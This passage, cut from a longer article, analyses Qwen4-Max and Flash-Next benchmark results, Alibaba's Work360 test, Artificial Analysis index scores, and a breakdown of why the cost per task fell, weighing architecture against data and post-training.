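| BBH | 90.87 | 89.41 | +1.46 |
| GPQA | 51.42 | 51.52 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K | 93.29 | 92.95 | +0.34 |
| MATH | 72.78 | 74.38 | −1.60 |
| EvalPlus | 78.76 | 78.06 | +0.70 |
| MultiPL-E | 79.09 | 81.68 | −2.59 |
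| SWEBench-Pretrain | 50.99 | 49.24 | +1.75 |
| MGSM | 89.33 | 85.42 | +3.91 |
| MMMLU | 84.86 | 84.53 | +0.33 |
| INCLUDE | 78.40 | 78.90 | −0.50 |

Flash-Next leads on eight of the 14 tests, and its average score across all 14 is 0.6 points higher. Its biggest lead is on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Several of the other gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

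SWEBench-Pretrain is a weaker test of programming than its name suggests, because a patch can score well without fixing the bug. Base models can't yet work as agents, so the Qwen team gives them a bug description and the relevant files, then measures how closely the model's patch resembles the correct one.

What makes the table impressive is that Flash-Next's training took only about a ninth of the computation.

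The architecture may not explain all of that. Flash-Next also used a new optimiser and new training settings, and the Qwen team doesn't say that the two models were trained on the same texts. Better data can also let a model reach the same scores with fewer tokens.

### Alibaba's tests of the finished model

Alibaba built Work360, a test of professional work, to evaluate the finished Qwen4-Max. The test covers 26 broad fields, 182 subfields and 721 specialities, according to *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨亮, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Qwen4-Max scored 52.69 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 47.74.

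That is a 10% improvement, but neither 杨亮 nor 凤凰网 explains how the test is graded, so it isn't clear whether a score of 52.69 means that about half the tasks were good enough to use. Because Alibaba developed both the test and the model, it may also have trained the model on similar work.

The savings in tokens are larger than the gain in score. At equal performance on Work360, Qwen4-Max used about 24% fewer tokens than its predecessor at the Xhigh setting and 35% fewer at High. Users can choose between these settings to control how much the model reasons before it answers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, it used 48% fewer tokens at Xhigh and 49% fewer at High.

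Alibaba also published scores on 16 benchmarks. By Park's count, Qwen4-Max came first on four, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other 12.

Qwen4-Max's programming results vary widely between tests. On DeepSWE v1.1, it scored 75.7, just above Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, according to Stan. Flash-Next and Qwen4-35B-A3B scored much lower on the same test. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qwen4-Max scored only 48.5, compared with 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

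The launch also included demonstrations. In one, according to 凤凰网, the model cut the human work needed to program the machining of a car part from 475 minutes to 24. In another, it worked for 48 hours without help, searching 2.7 million candidate molecules for a new coolant, which was then synthesised. These cases show what the model can do when it succeeds, but we don't know how many attempts failed.

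### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the index, so developers have less opportunity to train on them.

The scores and costs below come from 一水 (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and from Schock (2026), in *Qwen4-Max: Alibabas KI-Modell billiger, doch nicht an der Spitze*, a German news report:

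| Model | Intelligence Index, November 2026 | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $3.68 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | $3.27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34 | $10.02 |

Qwen4-Max scores nine points higher on the index than its predecessor but 22 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2. It is also three points behind Kimi, and its weakness on Terminal-Bench explains much of that gap. Artificial Analysis measured 48% for Qwen4-Max on that test and 67% for Kimi, close to the figures Alibaba published. The test makes up a tenth of the index, so it accounts for 1.9 of the three points if the index is a simple weighted average.

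The index is a poor test of Qwen4-Max's million-token window. Version 5 dropped AA-LCR, the benchmark Artificial Analysis had used to test reasoning over long texts. Agent tasks can still build up long histories, but the score doesn't separately measure how well the model uses them.

Qwen4-Max does better in some specialised rankings. On the Vals Index, which covers finance, law and tax, it scored 63.20%, above Kimi's 62.52%. It came sixth in Code Arena's web development ranking, just behind GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

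DesignArena placed Qwen4-Max fourth for presentations and fifth for spreadsheets. Its spreadsheet rating was 379 Elo points above that of Qwen3.7-Max. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the newer model's spreadsheets about 90% of the time. Voters judge the results by looking at them, so they may prefer a spreadsheet that contains a wrong formula.

### Why a task costs less

On Work360, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62%. A provider charges separately for new input, for cached input (text it has processed before and can reuse) and for output. The prices below are per million tokens, from *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price-tracking site, with the old price for cached input calculated from the 70% cut that Schock and Park report:

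| Type of token | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $1.50 | −25% |
| Cached input | $0.25 | $0.075 | −70% |
| Output | $6.00 | $4.50 | −25% |

Storing a text in the cache costs $1.88 per million tokens, slightly more than sending it as ordinary input. The user recovers the extra cost the first time they send the text again.

Alibaba hasn't published how many tokens of each type a Work360 task uses, but we can estimate how much each change saved. Suppose that all three types fell by the same percentage, and apply the changes one after another:

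| Cost of a Work360 task | With 35% fewer tokens | With 24% fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | $4.43 | $4.43 |
| After the token savings | $2.88 | $3.37 |
| After cutting all prices by 25% | $2.16 | $2.53 |
| After the further cut for cached input | $1.67 | $1.67 |

The last step is the remainder needed to reach Alibaba's figure. For the numbers to fit, cached input must have made up about 38% of the old bill in the first case and 56% in the second. Both are plausible for an agent that repeatedly rereads its own history. If we measure each change by the percentage it takes off the bill, token savings account for slightly less than half of the total reduction in the first case and about 30% in the second, and price cuts account for the rest.

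In yuan, the cost fell by 58%, from 26.58 to 11.16. At the exchange rate 一水 uses, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the new yuan cost equals the new dollar cost, but the old yuan cost converts to about $3.96 instead of $4.43. Qwen3.8-Max was therefore apparently about a tenth cheaper in China, which made the saving there smaller.

Artificial Analysis found an even larger fall on its own tasks, from $10.02 to $3.27. It also found that output tokens fell from about 171,000 to 105,000 per task. At the listed prices, the output cost $1.03 with the old model and $0.47 with the new one, so input accounts for about 92% of the saving. This fits the company's estimate, which Schock reports, that input tokens make up 85–90% of the cost.

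Writing less can still reduce the input bill, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 60-step task sends about 3.7 million input tokens in total and a 40-step task sends 1.6 million, so taking a third fewer steps cuts the input by 55%.

We can't tell how much of the 69% fall in input cost came from this. If nearly all the input was cached, the 70% price cut explains the fall by itself. If none of it was, the number of input tokens must have fallen by 58%. The cached share was probably between these extremes. If input tokens fell by the same 39% as output tokens, cached text made up about 54% of the old input bill.

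A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a low price per task. Qwen4-Max's output tokens cost less than a tenth as much as those of GPT-6 Astra, according to 一水. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 12 points higher than Qwen4-Max on the index and cost less than half as much per task.

### Price as evidence about the architecture

Input and output prices were cut by 25%, as was the number of active parameters, but Alibaba's cost of running the model doesn't fall in proportion to active parameters. The chips still have to store the whole backbone and, with many users at once, read most of it.

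The 70% cut in the price of cached input may be partly due to QSA, which greatly reduces the computation needed to use a long stored text. But QSA doesn't shrink the KV cache, and three-quarters of Qwen3.8-Max's layers already used GDN. Alibaba may simply have wanted to attract agent developers, for whom cached input matters most.

Temporary discounts can change the price a lot without any change to the architecture. Until 25 November, Alibaba took 80% off during the day and 92% off at night, Beijing time, according to GYIBB's *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)* (2026), a fairly weak source because it is a digest of user comments. If the discounts applied to the list price, a million input tokens cost $0.30 during the day and $0.12 at night. The larger night discount may partly reflect idle chips, and Alibaba may have offered both discounts to win customers.

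The price tracker also lists a model called Qwen3.8 Max Prime at $4 for input and $12 for output, twice the price of Qwen3.8-Max. If Prime is the same model with faster service, as the name suggests, the higher price has nothing to do with the design. Prices also include a profit margin or a loss, which Alibaba hasn't disclosed.

Speed measurements would be better evidence, but on launch day the tracker had no figures for Qwen4-Max's time to first token or tokens per second. The QSA speedups in the Flash-Next paper are for the attention module alone. Even measurements of Alibaba's service would reflect its chips, software and number of users as well as the architecture. A fair test would run Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.8-Max on the same hardware with equally long prompts, which outsiders can't do without Qwen4-Max's weights.

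### Architecture, data and post-training

The best evidence for the architecture's effect on quality is the Qwen team's production-scale comparison. With the same data and optimiser, the complete Flash-Next design had a loss 0.058 lower than the Qwen3.5 design.

At four bytes per token, a loss reduction of 0.058 equals about 0.021 bits per byte. Qwen4-Max-Base improved by 0.074 bits per byte on knowledge texts, more than three times as much. If the architecture helps the two models equally, most of that improvement came from something else, such as better data, longer training or the optimiser.

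This estimate is rough because the loss reduction was measured on Flash-Next's training text and the BPB scores on Alibaba's test texts. The n-gram table may also help more with facts than with average text, and the gain could grow or shrink later in training. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that the architecture explains the whole 13%.

Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. The removal probably had little effect on most scores, but it confirms that Qwen4-Max's training data changed along with its architecture.

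Post-training probably explains most of the reduction in tokens. GDN, QSA and a smaller set of active experts reduce the computation per token, but none of them directly makes an answer shorter. Developers can train a model to reason more briefly or to solve a task with fewer tool calls. A better base model may also help, because it has fewer mistakes to correct.

Post-training can also raise scores without a new architecture. Alibaba updated Qwen3.8-Max on 2 September, a month after its release. According to a headline shared by NewMaxx (2026) in *Alibaba’s Qwen-3.8-Max-0902 Debuts With The Weirdest Flex Ever*, the update brought the model level with Claude Fable 5 without a new version number. A headline is weak evidence for so large a gain, but the architecture almost certainly stayed the same because the update came so soon after release.

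一水 and Schock don't say which version of Qwen3.8-Max scored 34 on the Intelligence Index. If it was the August version, part of the nine-point gain may have come from the September update, which kept the old design.

To separate the causes, someone would have to give Qwen3.8-Max-Base the same post-training as Qwen4-Max and compare the finished models. Only Alibaba has the data and methods to do that.
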